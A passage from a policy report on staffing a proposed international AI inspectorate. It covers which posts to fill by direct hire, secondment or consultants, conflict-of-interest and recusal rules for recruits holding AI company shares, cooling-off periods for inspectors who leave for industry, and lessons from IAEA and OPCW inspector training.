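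The treaty should also list the subjects that inspectors may discuss with each other, and before the first visit each state should give its citizens standing permission to discuss them. Engineers whose governments will not let them travel could analyze records in a regional office. If a state refuses even that, the inspectorate should not accept staff on loan from that state, because it would be training people it could not use.

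### Assigning a route to each post

A staffing planner could put each post through the questions below, stopping at the first "yes".

1. Does the person sign findings, choose sites, protect informants or vet colleagues? Hire directly.
2. Does the work depend on knowledge that governments keep secret, such as weapons design? Borrow someone for a fixed term.
3. Could another team repeat the work and compare the results? Use laboratories or evaluators, and have staff repeat a sample of it.
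4. Does the work take up less than half the year? Use the roster or a consultant.

Posts that get four "no" answers should go to direct hires. The order of the questions matters because an informant's name or a disputed finding needs protection even when an outsider could do the job more cheaply.

| Post | Usual route | First six months |
|---|---|---|
| Chief inspectors and arms-control analysts | Direct hire | Direct hire, starting with former IAEA and OPCW staff |
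| Investigators and security officers | Direct hire | Direct hire, even if posts stay empty for a time |
| Machine-learning engineers who read logs | Direct hire | Loans from national AI institutes; consultants |
| Chip and data-center inspectors | Direct hire, with a roster for busy periods | Loans from government supercomputing centers |
| Weapons and cyber experts for model tests | Loans | Loans |
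| Engineers who attack the inspectorate's own tools | Consultants and joint university posts | Consultants |
| Technicians who take chips apart | Designated laboratories | Two or three laboratories on provisional contracts |
| Routine model testers | Evaluators whom the inspectorate picks and pays | National AI institutes |
| Interpreters | Direct hire, with a roster | Freelancers whom the host did not propose |

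Blix planned to recruit a core staff first and then everyone else, and an AI inspectorate could do the same. The director-general would hire perhaps 20 people in the first two months, mostly chief inspectors, analysts and security officers. These jobs don't require frontier experience, and other international organizations already employ many people with suitable skills. Meanwhile, governments would send about 20 data-center and machine-learning specialists whose names they had submitted before the treaty took effect.

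Working at the IAEA's average rate, 20 specialists on loan would manage about 520 field days in six months, enough for a team of four to spend five days at each of 26 data centers. They should begin with the largest sites and concentrate on counting chips, which takes less equipment and AI expertise than checking what the chips have computed. The inspectorate should describe the results as a baseline and avoid judging compliance until its own engineers have revisited some of the sites.

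The inspectorate would remove some of the suspicion by paying the lent specialists itself. At the British institute's top ordinary salary, 20 people would cost about $2 million for six months, before pensions and travel, so an inspectorate with a budget has no good reason to take them for free. The loan agreements should also forbid governments to recall inspectors during a mission or ask them for private reports. Each lent inspector should work alongside someone from another country, with a directly hired chief inspector in charge.

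Every loan should have an end date. If too few direct hires have arrived after six months, the director-general could extend the loans once but would have to explain the delay to the member states. Many Security Council members expected UNSCOM to finish its work within about a year, which may be why the Council never gave it a permanent staff. It still relied on borrowed staff when the Council replaced it more than eight years later.

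## Taking on people from AI companies: shares, secrecy duties and recusal

Consultants and staff on loan from governments can cover the first months, but an inspectorate that has to read training logs will eventually need people who have worked at frontier AI companies. Many will still own shares in their former company and have a duty to keep its secrets, and they may hope to return to it.

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, expect some assessors of AI models to come from AI companies and hold shares they cannot yet sell. They cite research on financial auditing showing that such incentives tilt findings toward what management wants, even without outright fraud. According to Stein and colleagues, the most independent auditors may be less efficient and flexible, while private auditors who share interests with the companies they audit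 do poor work.

### How each tie could bend an inspection

Suppose an engineer leaves company A, one of five that the inspectorate covers. She owns $600,000 of A's shares outright (her vested shares). A had promised her another $600,000 of shares in installments over three years if she stayed (her unvested shares). These figures are invented but modest compared with some of the pay packages described earlier.

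If her report stops one of A's training runs and the share price falls by 10%, her vested shares lose $60,000, about five months of a mid-grade inspector's take-home pay in Vienna. She could avoid this loss without falsifying anything, by accepting an explanation for a gap in the log that she would have questioned at another company. Shares can also come with conditions. In 2024, OpenAI withdrew exit agreements under which former staff who criticized the company could have lost their vested shares. An inspector who held shares on such terms might lose them by writing an honest report.

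People who resign normally lose their unvested shares, so hers would create a conflict only if A let her keep them, for instance by putting her on leave. She would then receive $200,000 of shares a year, which after tax is about as much as the inspectorate would pay her.

Her shares in A could also make her too strict with A's competitors. If she halted company B's largest run and A's price rose by 5%, her vested shares would gain $30,000. This bias is harder to notice because strictness looks like diligence. An inspector can also have an indirect stake in a company. Google owns part of Anthropic and Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, so an inspector who replaced her OpenAI shares with Microsoft shares would still have a stake in OpenAI.

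An inspector who has been promised her old job back at an AI company has a reason to keep her former manager happy, and an oral promise would not appear in any list of her assets. She may also have close friends at the company. If she left after a quarrel, the company will say that she came back to get revenge.

### What the existing rules require

The strictest rule, section 208 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, makes it a crime for federal officials to take a substantial part in any matter in which they have a financial interest. The ban also covers the interests of their spouses, minor children and outside employers, and of anyone with whom they have "any arrangement concerning prospective employment", which includes a company that has promised to take them back. An official can obtain a waiver, but only in advance, in writing and after full disclosure.

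The ban applies only if the matter will have a "direct and predictable effect" on the interest. The size of the gain or loss is irrelevant, according to the US Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR). In one of the regulations' examples, an official who owns most of a computer company may help to choose a contractor for a library's computers even though one of her company's competitors has bid, because any effect on her company is "at most indirect and speculative". By that reasoning, the engineer could keep her shares in A and inspect B. The reasoning may be sensible for a library's computer contract, but it would cause trouble for an AI inspectorate. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a halt to one company's largest run could plausibly benefit the others.

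American agencies can go further and ban their staff from owning certain shares or stock options if holding them would make a reasonable person doubt the agency's impartiality. The ban can also cover spouses and minor children if the agency shows a good reason. Staff normally get up to 90 days to sell, and all the other restrictions apply until they do. An inspectorate should adopt a similar ban instead of relying on the criminal rule. It would have no criminal courts, and international officials usually have immunity for their official acts, so it would have to rely mainly on dismissal.

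A separate rule covers past employment. *Personal and business relationships* (Office of Government Ethics, 2025) calls for officials to recuse themselves for one year from matters involving a former employer if a reasonable person would question their impartiality. The agency can still let an official take part if the government's need for that person outweighs the doubt about impartiality. It considers the sensitivity of the matter and the difficulty of reassigning the work, among other factors, but may not consider the official's reputation for honesty. In one example, a new employee of the Securities and Exchange Commission is assigned to an insider trading investigation at the brokerage where he recently worked. The agency might keep him off that investigation but let him review one of the brokerage's routine filings.

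The same regulation gives some guidance on loyalty and grievance. An official testing a jet engine should consider how their involvement would look if a lifelong best friend runs the division that makes it. Moral and political views, however, do not disqualify anyone. By analogy, an inspector whom A fired or who is suing A should not work on matters involving A, but one who thinks the whole industry is moving too fast can.

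The US government also reduces the cost of forced sales. An official whose agency tells her to sell assets can apply for a certificate of divestiture, which lets her defer the capital gains tax if she puts the proceeds into permitted investments in time, according to a notice by the Office of Government Ethics. She must have the certificate before she sells. The current rule, as reproduced on CustomsMobile, lists attracting and retaining highly qualified staff among its purposes. The scheme covers the executive branch, so an inspectorate's member states would have to pass similar laws for its staff.

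International organizations' conflict-of-interest rules have focused more on governments than on companies. The IAEA's Statute and the Chemical Weapons Convention forbid staff to take instructions from any outside source, but neither mentions shares. UN staff who deal officially with a business in which they have a financial interest must disclose that interest, and must normally either sell it or withdraw from the matter. But the UN requires regular financial disclosure mainly from directors and more senior officials, and from staff who handle purchasing or investments. An AI inspector at P-4, a grade below director, would not have to file automatically, even though she might decide whether a log is genuine. An inspectorate should base its disclosure requirements on people's duties rather than their grade.

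The EU's AI Act comes closer to what an inspectorate needs. Members of its scientific panel must be independent of any AI provider, and the public can read their declarations of interests. But the EU probably loses fewer candidates for this part-time panel to the independence rule than an employer would if it needed full-time engineers with recent industry experience.

### How governments have treated people with a company past

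The US government has recently relaxed its approach in order to recruit technologists. Its Tech Force program seeks about 1,000 of them, according to MeriTalk. Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026) reports that more than 100 would be managers from over twenty partner companies, including OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Some would work for the government on unpaid leave while their company shares continued to vest.

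A separate law, section 209, bans outside pay for government work. The Justice Department's *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209 to Continued Receipt* (2026) explains why the arrangement can be lawful, which depends mainly on whether the company intends the shares as pay for government service. The department thought it did not, because the company had awarded the shares earlier under its usual scheme, and they would vest in the same way during any other kind of leave. New awards during government service could be a problem. The department also advised companies to nominate people for the program only after making any discretionary awards.

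The department's conclusion depends on assumptions that would not hold for an inspector. It assumed that participants would stay out of any matter affecting their home company and would work on separate technical projects without making policy. It also assumed that the company was large and listed, with many kinds of customers, and it did not consider shares in start-ups. An AI inspector would have direct influence over companies in the same small industry, some of which may not be listed.

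The arrangement has critics even for ordinary government work. Richard Painter, an ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, told Nextgov/FCW that advising on AI while holding AI stock would have been "a no-go" there. *The Trump administration is blurring the public and private sector workforce* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Scott Kupor, head of the Office of Personnel Management, would not rule out conflicts of interest.

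In June 2026, Kupor reported selling between $1.7 million and $3.5 million of shares in Robinhood, another Tech Force partner. The ethics watchdog CREW filed a complaint, *IG must investigate OPM Director Scott Kupor's potential financial conflicts of interest*, but its allegations remain unproven. The complaint is still a reason to make an inspectorate's managers follow the same rules as its inspectors, since managers choose the sites and the teams.

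The national AI institutes handle conflicts of interest inconsistently. When Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had backed Anthropic, became chair of the taskforce that grew into the British institute, he agreed to give up his holdings in companies that build frontier models. At the American center, Collin Burns reportedly lost the director's job because of his past at Anthropic. Selling shares cannot remove a conflict that comes from a former job, so recruits need to know beforehand which former jobs count as conflicts and for how long.

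California has done the most work on conflicts of interest among AI evaluators. The law that creates its new registry of evaluators sets standards for their independence and integrity, and a second law creates a framework for independent verification organizations, according to Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). In November, the governor's expert panel recommended that the state license auditors and withdraw the license of any that lose their independence. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the state would consider assigning evaluations itself.

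According to Jefferson Public Radio, more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter asking companies to use evaluators who disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest and keep full editorial control. The California measures mostly concern organizations. An inspectorate would also need rules for individuals, because an evaluation group can be independent while one of its engineers owns shares in the company she is testing.

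### One engineer and five companies

Suppose the engineer who left A has to help inspect all five companies, A to E. If A's shares trade on an exchange, she can sell the vested ones within 90 days. If $400,000 of their value is growth since she received them, she would owe $120,000 at a combined tax rate of about 30%, or roughly ten months of her new take-home pay. She might have had to pay this tax eventually, but not in the year her income fell. She lost the unvested shares when she resigned. After the sale she can inspect B, C, D and E, but not A until her recusal ends.

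If A is a private company, she may be unable to sell her shares until A arranges a sale, which may take more than 90 days. The US rules allow more time in cases of unusual hardship, but the other restrictions still apply. The treaty could require covered companies to buy back the shares of anyone who joins the inspectorate, at the price in their latest share sale.

A blind trust, in which an independent trustee manages the shares without consulting her, would help less than it seems to, because she knows what she put into it. Under the American rules in the eCFR, the trustee must tell her when an original holding has been completely sold or has fallen below $1,000 in value. Until then, she can assume she still owns shares in A. Unvested and private shares are a problem because shares placed in the trust must be free of restrictions on their sale, unless the ethics office approves an exception.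 For listed shares, a trust does have the advantage that the trustee chooses when to sell, so nobody can accuse her of selling just before a damaging report.

With recusal alone, she could keep her shares in A and inspect the other four companies. But those shares would also give her a stake in the results at B, C, D and E. The table compares the American criminal rule, read as in the computer contract example, with a stricter rule that counts shares in rivals. Both columns assume she is also recused from A for the first year.

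| What she does | Companies open to her under the American rule | Companies open to her if shares in rivals count |
|---|---|---|
| Sells vested shares, loses the rest | 4 | 4, once she has sold |
| Puts vested shares in a blind trust, loses the rest | 4 | 0 until the trustee reports the sale, then 4 |
| Keeps vested shares and avoids A | 4 | 0 |
| Takes leave from A, and her shares keep vesting | 4 | 0 |

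The American rule is too weak for this purpose because it leaves her the same four companies whether she sells everything or stays on A's staff list.

Shares in competitors of the inspected company matter even more when countries inspect each other's AI companies. An American whom the US government sends to inspect Chinese companies would never inspect her former employer, so a rule about former employers would not affect her. Her main conflict would be her shares in an American competitor, which the criminal conflict-of-interest rule might well not cover.

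Recusing engineers from work on their former employers makes inspections only slightly harder to staff. Suppose the inspectorate has 20 engineers with frontier experience and needs four of them at each of the five companies. It can fill every team unless one company supplied more than 16 of the 20. Recusal does, however, keep the people who know a company best off its inspection team, and under the American rules they may not supervise the work or advise on it either. Much of what they knew about the company will be out of date by the time a two-year recusal ends, so the inspectorate should hire them for their general skill and not count on their inside knowledge.

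### Secrecy duties

Confidentiality agreements normally still apply after someone leaves the company. Suppose the engineer notices at B that some computing jobs never reach the main log, and recognizes the method because A used something similar. She can report what she found at B, but if she explains how she recognized it, she may reveal one of A's secrets, and A could sue her. The law usually lets people use their general skill in a new job, but it is often unclear whether a piece of knowledge is general skill or a trade secret.

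The IAEA's Statute forbids staff to reveal industrial secrets they learn through their official duties, but it does not cover secrets they bring from earlier jobs. An AI treaty should require member states to make confidentiality agreements unenforceable against anyone who gives the inspectorate evidence about compliance. For everything else, the agreements should remain in force, and recruits should bring no documents, code or devices from their old jobs. Companies would then have less reason to fear that a competitor's former employee is passing on their methods.

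Non-compete clauses, which bar people from working for a competitor for a set time, should matter less because an inspectorate does not compete with AI companies. California does not enforce most of them. Elsewhere, a company might still argue that its former engineer will share its secrets with colleagues from rival companies, so the treaty should declare that working for the inspectorate does not break such a clause.

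Sometimes a recruit will know that her old employer is breaking the agreement. She should then be a witness and take no part in the inspection, because the company could otherwise claim that she had found only what she expected to find. Investigators would take her statement, protect her as they would any informant, and send other people to check her claims. California's panel recommended extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, and a similar rule in the treaty would cover her.

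### Would strict rules leave anyone to hire?

President Kennedy warned in 1961 that badly designed ethics rules could create "wholly unnecessary obstacles" to recruitment, and the Justice Department quoted him when it approved the Tech Force arrangement. The warning applies strongly to AI, where shares can be a large part of an engineer's pay.

Strict rules would probably cost recruits less than this suggests, however. The engineer would lose her unvested shares if she resigned for almost any job, although another AI company might compensate her. A ban on holdings would add the early tax bill and the loss of any future rise in the value of her vested shares. If the price tripled, she would miss out on $1.2 million. Some engineers who believe in their company will decline the job for that reason, but there seem to be no figures on how many.

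The argument for strict rules is that an inspector's conflict of interest can discredit a correct finding. Suppose the inspectorate reports that a Chinese company ran a banned training run, and it emerges that the engineer who read the logs owns shares in an American competitor. China could dismiss the finding without discussing the logs. Iraq used the national loyalties of UNSCOM's inspectors in much the same way. A government determined to reject a finding will find a pretext even if the inspectors have no conflicts, but the shares would also give other member states a good reason to doubt the inspectorate.

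This argument justifies a strict rule on shares more than on past employment. An expert can sell shares, given time and a buyer, but can't undo four years at A. A workable statute might ban anyone who chooses sites, collects evidence or signs findings from holding shares, options or unvested awards in any covered company or its main owners and suppliers. It should allow no waivers, but it could exempt broad investment funds in which such companies are a small part. Recusal from matters involving a former employer could last two years, twice the usual American period, and then end automatically.

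Companies could offset part of the cost to recruits by speeding up the vesting of their shares. The US Justice Department noted that it had once approved such a deal for a federal employee because the company had made similar agreements with other former staff. The treaty could require covered companies to do this on identical terms for everyone the inspectorate hires, and the recruits would then sell their shares. American rules impose a two-year recusal after certain special payments from a former employer, but these recruits would already be recused from matters involving that employer for two years.

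Companies would object to paying their own engineers to leave. If they succeeded, the inspectorate could pay instead. Fully compensating 20 engineers who each lost $600,000 would be a one-time cost of $12 million, about 9% of the yearly budget in the earlier illustration. Paying a third of their losses might be enough for the people most interested in the work.

The company under inspection should not settle disputes about inspectors' conflicts of interest. When OpenAI announced four outside assessors in November 2026, it kept the right in many cases to approve each member of their teams, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). A company with that power could reject the most capable inspector by claiming a conflict of interest. The treaty could instead let companies and governments submit evidence of a conflict to an ethics office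 with staff from several countries, which would have to decide within, say, ten days. The office should publish each inspector's former employers and current recusals but keep their finances confidential, because a list of inspectors with money problems would be very useful to a foreign intelligence service.

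## Rules for inspectors who leave for industry

The engineer who left company A will probably return to industry one day, and a ban on holdings does not address that. Suppose company B wants to hire her after she has spent three years inspecting it and its competitors. She may have been lenient with B in her last months, for example by accepting its explanation for a missing log without repeating the calculation. She might have done this even if B had promised her nothing, because she could guess that difficult inspectors get fewer job offers.

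She could also take to B what she learned at C, D and E, such as how they prepare their data and which experiments failed. She would not have to copy any files. If C gave up on a training method after two months, telling B could save B from spending two months on it too.

Permanently banning inspectors from working in industry would do too much harm. An engineer will accept UN pay more readily if the post leads to a good job afterwards. Former inspectors also help companies comply, because they know which records an inspector will ask for and can get a company to keep them properly. But they also know what inspectors fail to check, so a dishonest company would want to hire them too.

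### Moves that have already happened

Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, the American center's predecessor, left in February 2025. She had overseen agreements that let the institute test models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release (Insurance Journal, 2025). She joined Anthropic in March, according to The Daily Beast, and her biographical note in Fortune gives her title as Head of Beneficial Deployments (Kelly, 2025). Nothing in these reports suggests that she favored Anthropic while in office, but an inspectorate would find it hard to defend a move from overseeing tests of a company's models to working for that company in about a month.

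In September 2026 Paul Christiano joined the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and its safety committee, while remaining a senior technical adviser at the American center. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he would recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The recusal sensibly covers competitors' models too, because a bad result for a competitor could help OpenAI. But it keeps one of the center's best-known experts away from its central task, evaluating models.

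Christiano's reasons for joining the OpenAI board were not obviously financial. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years, and hoped to reduce it from inside OpenAI. An inspector with similar fears might also decide that a company is the best place to act on them, so higher pay would not keep everyone.

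In Britain, Matt Clifford helped build the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute. He joined Anthropic at the start of September 2026 to manage relations with governments outside North America, and planned to go on chairing ARIA, a public research funder that buys a commercial license from Anthropic. A government department had reviewed the overlap and agreed that he could recuse himself from any conflicting business, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*. After an MP objected, he announced his resignation from ARIA within five days of joining Anthropic. The chair of the parliamentary committee then asked to see the department's assessments. An inspectorate should publish such decisions when it makes them, because a private approval gives little protection in a dispute.

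Many others have made similar moves. Dean Ball, an architect of President Trump's AI Action Plan, went to OpenAI in June 2026 to lead a policy team (Dina 2026, *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer*). *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (Beaty 2026) is a running list of moves from the Biden administration to the AI industry, kept for the Revolving Door Project, a campaign group. Most of the officials named here worked on policy, and companies mainly gain their contacts and understanding of government. Inspectors would bring knowledge of a company's competitors, so these cases are weak evidence of how often inspectors would pass on secrets. Technical staff can also leave for work outside industry, as Geoffrey Irving did when he left the British institute to found a nonprofit.

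### Three studies that disagree

Economists have tested whether overseers go easy on future employers, and the results depend on the job.

*The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia, Koh and Rajgopal, 2015) followed 336 lawyers at the US securities regulator through 284 civil cases about misleading accounts, brought between 1990 and 2007. It measured how much of investors' losses the regulator recovered, whether criminal proceedings followed, and whether the regulator named the chief executive as a defendant. Lawyers who later left for private law firms generally got tougher results, though the study found some signs of leniency in a smaller group based in Washington.

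Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, studied about a million decisions by US patent examiners, many of whom leave for law firms that file patent applications. Examiners granted roughly 13 to 18% more patents to the firms that later hired them than to others. Much of this leniency extended to other firms that might have hired them. The extra patents seem to have been worse, since later inventors cited them less.

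Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, used the published CVs of American bank regulators to trace when they changed jobs. More regulators left for banks in places and periods of intense enforcement, whereas the reverse would be expected if banks rewarded leniency. Lucca and colleagues suggest that complicated, strictly enforced rules make a regulator's knowledge more valuable to banks. Because the study compares whole states, it can't show whether a particular examiner went easy on a particular bank.

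The first two studies both look at individual decisions, so their results probably differ because the jobs differ. A securities lawyer argues in public against skilled opponents, and going easy would make her look weak to the law firms that might hire her, which want someone who wins. A patent examiner who grants an application pleases the applicant's lawyers, and usually nobody looks at the decision again.

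An AI inspector's work is closer to a patent examiner's. Few people could second-guess an inspector's decision to accept a company's explanation for a gap in a log. The temptation to be lenient may be even stronger for AI inspectors, because the future employer would be the inspected company itself and only a handful of such companies hire engineers with frontier skills. Inspectors would work in teams, which should help.

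An inspectorate could not detect this bias with statistics. Suppose an inspector normally accepts 70% of companies' explanations but 80% of B's. Confirming a difference that size by the usual standards takes about 290 decisions on B and as many on other companies, which would take about seven years at 40 decisions a year on each. The inspectorate should instead make the work more like the securities lawyer's. Inspectors could write down why they accepted each explanation, and a colleague from another team could check a random selection. When an inspector joins a covered company, others could re-examine everything she cleared there in her last year.

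### The rules in force

American law hardly restricts which job an official takes next. Section 207 of title 18 of the U.S. Code mainly limits contact with the government. Former officials may never try to influence it on behalf of someone else in a specific case that they personally worked on, and senior officials may not lobby their old agency on any matter for a year after leaving. Kelly could therefore join Anthropic immediately. The rule for bank examiners, in section 1820(k) of title 12, is a much closer model for inspectors. Anyone who served as a bank's senior examiner for at least two of their last twelve months at their agency may not accept pay from that bank for a year after leaving.

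Article 16 of the EU Staff Regulations gives the employer more discretion. For two years after leaving, former officials must report any new occupation. If the new job relates to their last three years of work and could conflict with the institution's legitimate interests, the institution can forbid it or set conditions. If the institution doesn't respond within 30 working days, the official may go ahead. The rule is flexible, but a recruit can't know in advance which jobs the institution would forbid.

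Britain's business appointment rules cover civil servants of every grade, according to Civil Service World's *Revolving-doors shakeup*. ACOBA, the advisory committee that ruled on the most senior cases, closed on 13 October 2025. The Civil Service Commission, which also approves the British institute's fast-track hiring, now advises on senior officials, and the prime minister's adviser on ministerial standards handles former ministers. Ministers who seriously breach the rules should repay their severance money, according to the statement published by Parallel Parliament (2025). Departments still decide the vast majority of cases (Stuart, *Advising on exits*), so an ordinary engineer leaving the institute would not need an independent body's approval. ACOBA's last chair warned that restructuring alone was not enough, according to Civil Service World's *The end of Acoba*.

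Liam Booth-Smith, Rishi Sunak's chief of staff when Sunak was prime minister, wanted to work for Anthropic about eleven months after leaving office. ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025), one of the committee's late decisions, let him do so, but for two years from his last day in government he could not lobby the government, advise on bids for government contracts or work on policies he had been responsible for. He was also banned from using privileged information, with no end date. These conditions protect the government from its former staff, whereas an inspectorate would mostly need to protect companies from each other.

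The international bodies rely on secrecy obligations. UN and IAEA rules forbid staff to reveal or exploit unpublished official information, and the duty continues for life. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires OPCW staff to sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave.

| Rules | Limits on the next job | Secrecy after leaving |
|---|---|---|
| US section 207 | None on taking the job; limits on contacting the government | Under other laws |
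| US rule for bank examiners | One year without pay from a bank the person was in charge of examining | Under other laws |
| EU Article 16 | Employer can forbid related jobs for two years | For life |
| UK business appointment rules | Conditions, usually for up to two years | For life |
| UN | One year away from suppliers, for staff who handled their contracts | For life |
| IAEA | Apparently no general ban | For life |
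| OPCW | Apparently no general ban | Agreement lasts five years |

A five-year confidentiality duty would probably be long enough to protect most AI training methods, but it would be too short for security weaknesses in a data center or the names of informants, so an inspectorate should make the duty lifelong.

### Who could punish someone who has left

An international body can dismiss an employee who breaks its rules, but it has little power over former employees beyond refusing to rehire them and writing to their new employers. It could not threaten most of them with the loss of a pension, because UN staff who leave with less than five years' service withdraw their own contributions as a lump sum.

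National courts would have to handle leaks by former inspectors. Former UN officials keep immunity for their official acts, but telling a new employer about a rival's methods is not an official act. The courts would still need a law to apply, and in many countries it is unclear whether secrecy laws cover an oath to an international body. The 1957 Euratom treaty, under which European inspectors check civilian nuclear material, solves this problem in Article 194. Every member state must treat a breach of secrecy by current or former Euratom staff as a breach of its own secrecy laws, and must prosecute if another member state or the Commission requests it. An AI treaty could copy the article almost word for word.

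Companies would also ask who pays for the damage if an inspector breaches confidentiality. The Chemical Weapons Convention says that the OPCW is not liable for such breaches by its staff. An AI company whose main asset is its training method may refuse to accept that, so the treaty creating the AI inspectorate might need a compensation fund.

If a cooling-off period appeared only in the inspectorate's employment contract, an engineer who moved back to San Francisco could argue that it is an unenforceable non-compete clause. The treaty should therefore put a duty on companies as well, by having member states forbid covered companies to hire former inspectors during the period and fine those that do. Violations should be easy to spot, because there are few such companies and new employees usually announce their jobs online. American regulators can already remove a former examiner from a bank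 that hired them too early, bar them from the industry for up to five years, and fine them up to $250,000.

None of these rules apply to companies in countries outside the treaty. If the United States stayed out, an engineer could leave the inspectorate in Vienna and join OpenAI the next day, bound only by her duty of secrecy.

Under mutual inspection, Washington could easily enforce a cooling-off period on an American who had inspected Chinese companies, but it would have little reason to, because the United States would benefit if he took a Chinese method to an American company. Section 207 would not stop him, since it does not cover secrets passed to companies. Each side should therefore have to report where its former inspectors work, and the other side should be able to refuse new inspectors if too many former ones have gone straight into industry.

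### How wide, how long and on what pay

Barring inspectors from joining the companies they inspected discourages leniency, but protecting those companies' secrets also requires barring inspectors from joining competitors. An inspector barred only from company B, which she inspected, could still take B's methods to company C. The bank examiners' rule therefore addresses only leniency, and a ban for AI inspectors has to cover every company under the treaty. Inspectors could still work for a university, a national institute, a nonprofit or a company that does not train frontier models.

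The right length for a waiting period depends on how fast secrets lose their value. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, which gives a rough idea of the rate. If a secret loses half its value every 6 months, about 25% is left after one year and 6% after two. If it loses half every 24 months, about 71% is left after one year and 50% after two. A second year therefore adds only modest protection for slow-aging secrets, and it burdens the engineer as much as the first. Her skills also go stale while she waits.

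A cooling-off period deters people on short tours most. The engineer who could take home $325,000 a year in California gives up about $372,000 by spending two years in Vienna. If she then has to wait a year before joining a company, with the inspectorate still paying her the same salary, her loss rises by 50%, to $558,000. On a five-year tour, the same wait raises it by 20%, from about $930,000 to $1.12 million. These estimates apply if she would otherwise go straight back to a frontier company and earns nothing else during the wait.

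| Rule after a two-year tour | Effect on leniency | Effect on secrets | Extra cost to the engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy duty only | None | Depends on courts | None |
| One year away from inspected companies | Fairly strong | Almost none | None if a competitor hires her |
| One year away from all covered companies, unpaid | Moderate to strong | Moderate | Up to $325,000 |
| The same, on inspectorate pay | Moderate to strong | Moderate | About $186,000 |
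| Two years away from all covered companies, on inspectorate pay | Strong | Somewhat better | About $372,000 |

Paying people during the wait would cost the inspectorate little. With 60 engineers on five-year tours, 12 would leave each year, and paying them all for a year would cost $1.7 million. With two-year tours, 30 would leave each year, and the cost would be $4.2 million. Monthly payments would also give the inspectorate some power over people who have left, because it could stop paying anyone who broke the rules. It could also stop or reduce the payments when someone finds a permitted job, although an engineer with nothing to gain from working might then sit out the year.

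The length of the ban should depend on what a person saw in the last 12 months. Inspectors who read training code or research messages would wait a year. The rest would have only the secrecy duty and a ban of perhaps six months on joining a company they had inspected. Someone who counted chips and traced cables learned little that a competitor would want, and data-center engineers would be easier to recruit if they could return to industry at once. Borrowed staff and people called up from the roster should follow the same rules, or secrets would leak most easily through them.

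A cheaper rule applies before anyone resigns. Inspectors should tell the ethics office within a few days if a covered company approaches them about a job, and stop working on all covered companies' cases while they consider it. The inspectorate would also have to protect inspectors who report an approach and turn it down, by returning them to their cases as soon as they refuse. Otherwise a company could remove a troublesome inspector from its case by offering her a job.

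## Training people to be AI inspectors

Nobody has worked as an AI inspector before, so almost every recruit will be new to part of the job. An engineer from a frontier company knows what a training run looks like but has probably never questioned a witness, while a former chemical weapons inspector has questioned dozens but may never have seen a training log. The older inspectorates started from a similar position. When the OPCW trained its first inspectors in 1997, only a few had any experience with chemical weapons.

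### How the IAEA trains its inspectors

In 2001, according to the IAEA, its new inspectors took a ten-week introductory course that brought physicists, engineers and accountants to a common level. They learned how nuclear fuel is made and used, how to audit a plant's stock of nuclear material, and how to use seals, cameras and radiation detectors. They then carried out a practice inspection at a reactor, where they checked the records, verified the fuel and wrote up their findings. They went on their first missions with experienced colleagues, and within a year or two they took further courses on more complicated plants.

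By about 2010 the introductory course lasted three months. According to the IAEA, thirteen new inspectors from many countries took written and oral tests and finished with an exercise at a working nuclear plant. The agency's vacancy notices now mention six months of training. These figures may not cover the same things, but the agency has not found a way to shorten the preparation.

The IAEA added courses after 1991, when its job grew to include finding undeclared nuclear activities. One covers the signs of a hidden program. Another trains inspectors to notice and remember what they see in a building and to draw conclusions from it. AI inspectors would need both courses from the start, because an extra cable or an unexplained cooling unit may be the only visible sign of undeclared chips.

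Few developing countries have people with the experience that IAEA posts require, so the agency has run a traineeship since 1983. IAEA's *2027 Safeguards Traineeship Programme* (2026) offers up to nine places for about eight months. Governments nominate the candidates, who need a science or engineering degree and good English, and the agency prefers people from countries that have few staff in Vienna or little nuclear industry. Trainees may apply for IAEA posts afterward but are not guaranteed one, and the program is also meant to supply staff to national nuclear organizations.

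The stipend is about €3,000 in the first month and €2,050 a month after that. Over eight months, that is €17,350 per trainee, or about €156,000 for all nine, before travel, insurance and teaching. This is slightly more than one mid-grade inspector's yearly take-home pay. An AI inspectorate could use a similar program to bring in people from countries that have no frontier companies. Eight months could prepare a new graduate to count chips, trace sales or analyze public information, but it would not teach one to judge a training log.

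### How the OPCW trained its first inspectors

The first 148 OPCW trainees began on 12 January 1997, three and a half months before the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect. The OPCW's *Training of Group C Inspectors* (2004) describes a 20-week program, much of it spent in 14 countries, including China and Russia. The OPCW relied heavily on the few states that had handled chemical weapons or ran programs to protect against them. Some of these arrangements lasted decades. An Italian military center has trained more than 200 OPCW inspectors since 1997, according to Difesa Online's *11° corso OPAC al Centro Tecnico Logistico Interforze NBC*.

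The first inspections came so soon that 32 trainees left after the second of three modules to prepare for work in the United States in late June. OPCW's *Recruitment of Inspector Trainees for Training Group B* (1997) shows that the director-general appointed 110 inspectors and four assistants at the end of the course. He could not appoint 25 of the 146 people then on it because their countries had not ratified the convention. The course eventually produced 126 recruits, according to OPCW (1998), so at least five of the 25 must have joined later, presumably after their countries ratified.

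The OPCW trained another 82 candidates from January to May 1998, bringing the total to 230 people put through a 20-week course in under 17 months. That is more than the 188 inspectors in the earlier illustration. Finding suitable people was harder than training them, even though up to 1,500 applied for the second course. Seven months before that course started, the OPCW wanted 40 munitions specialists but had nine on its reserve list, and nobody had applied for its ten paramedic places.

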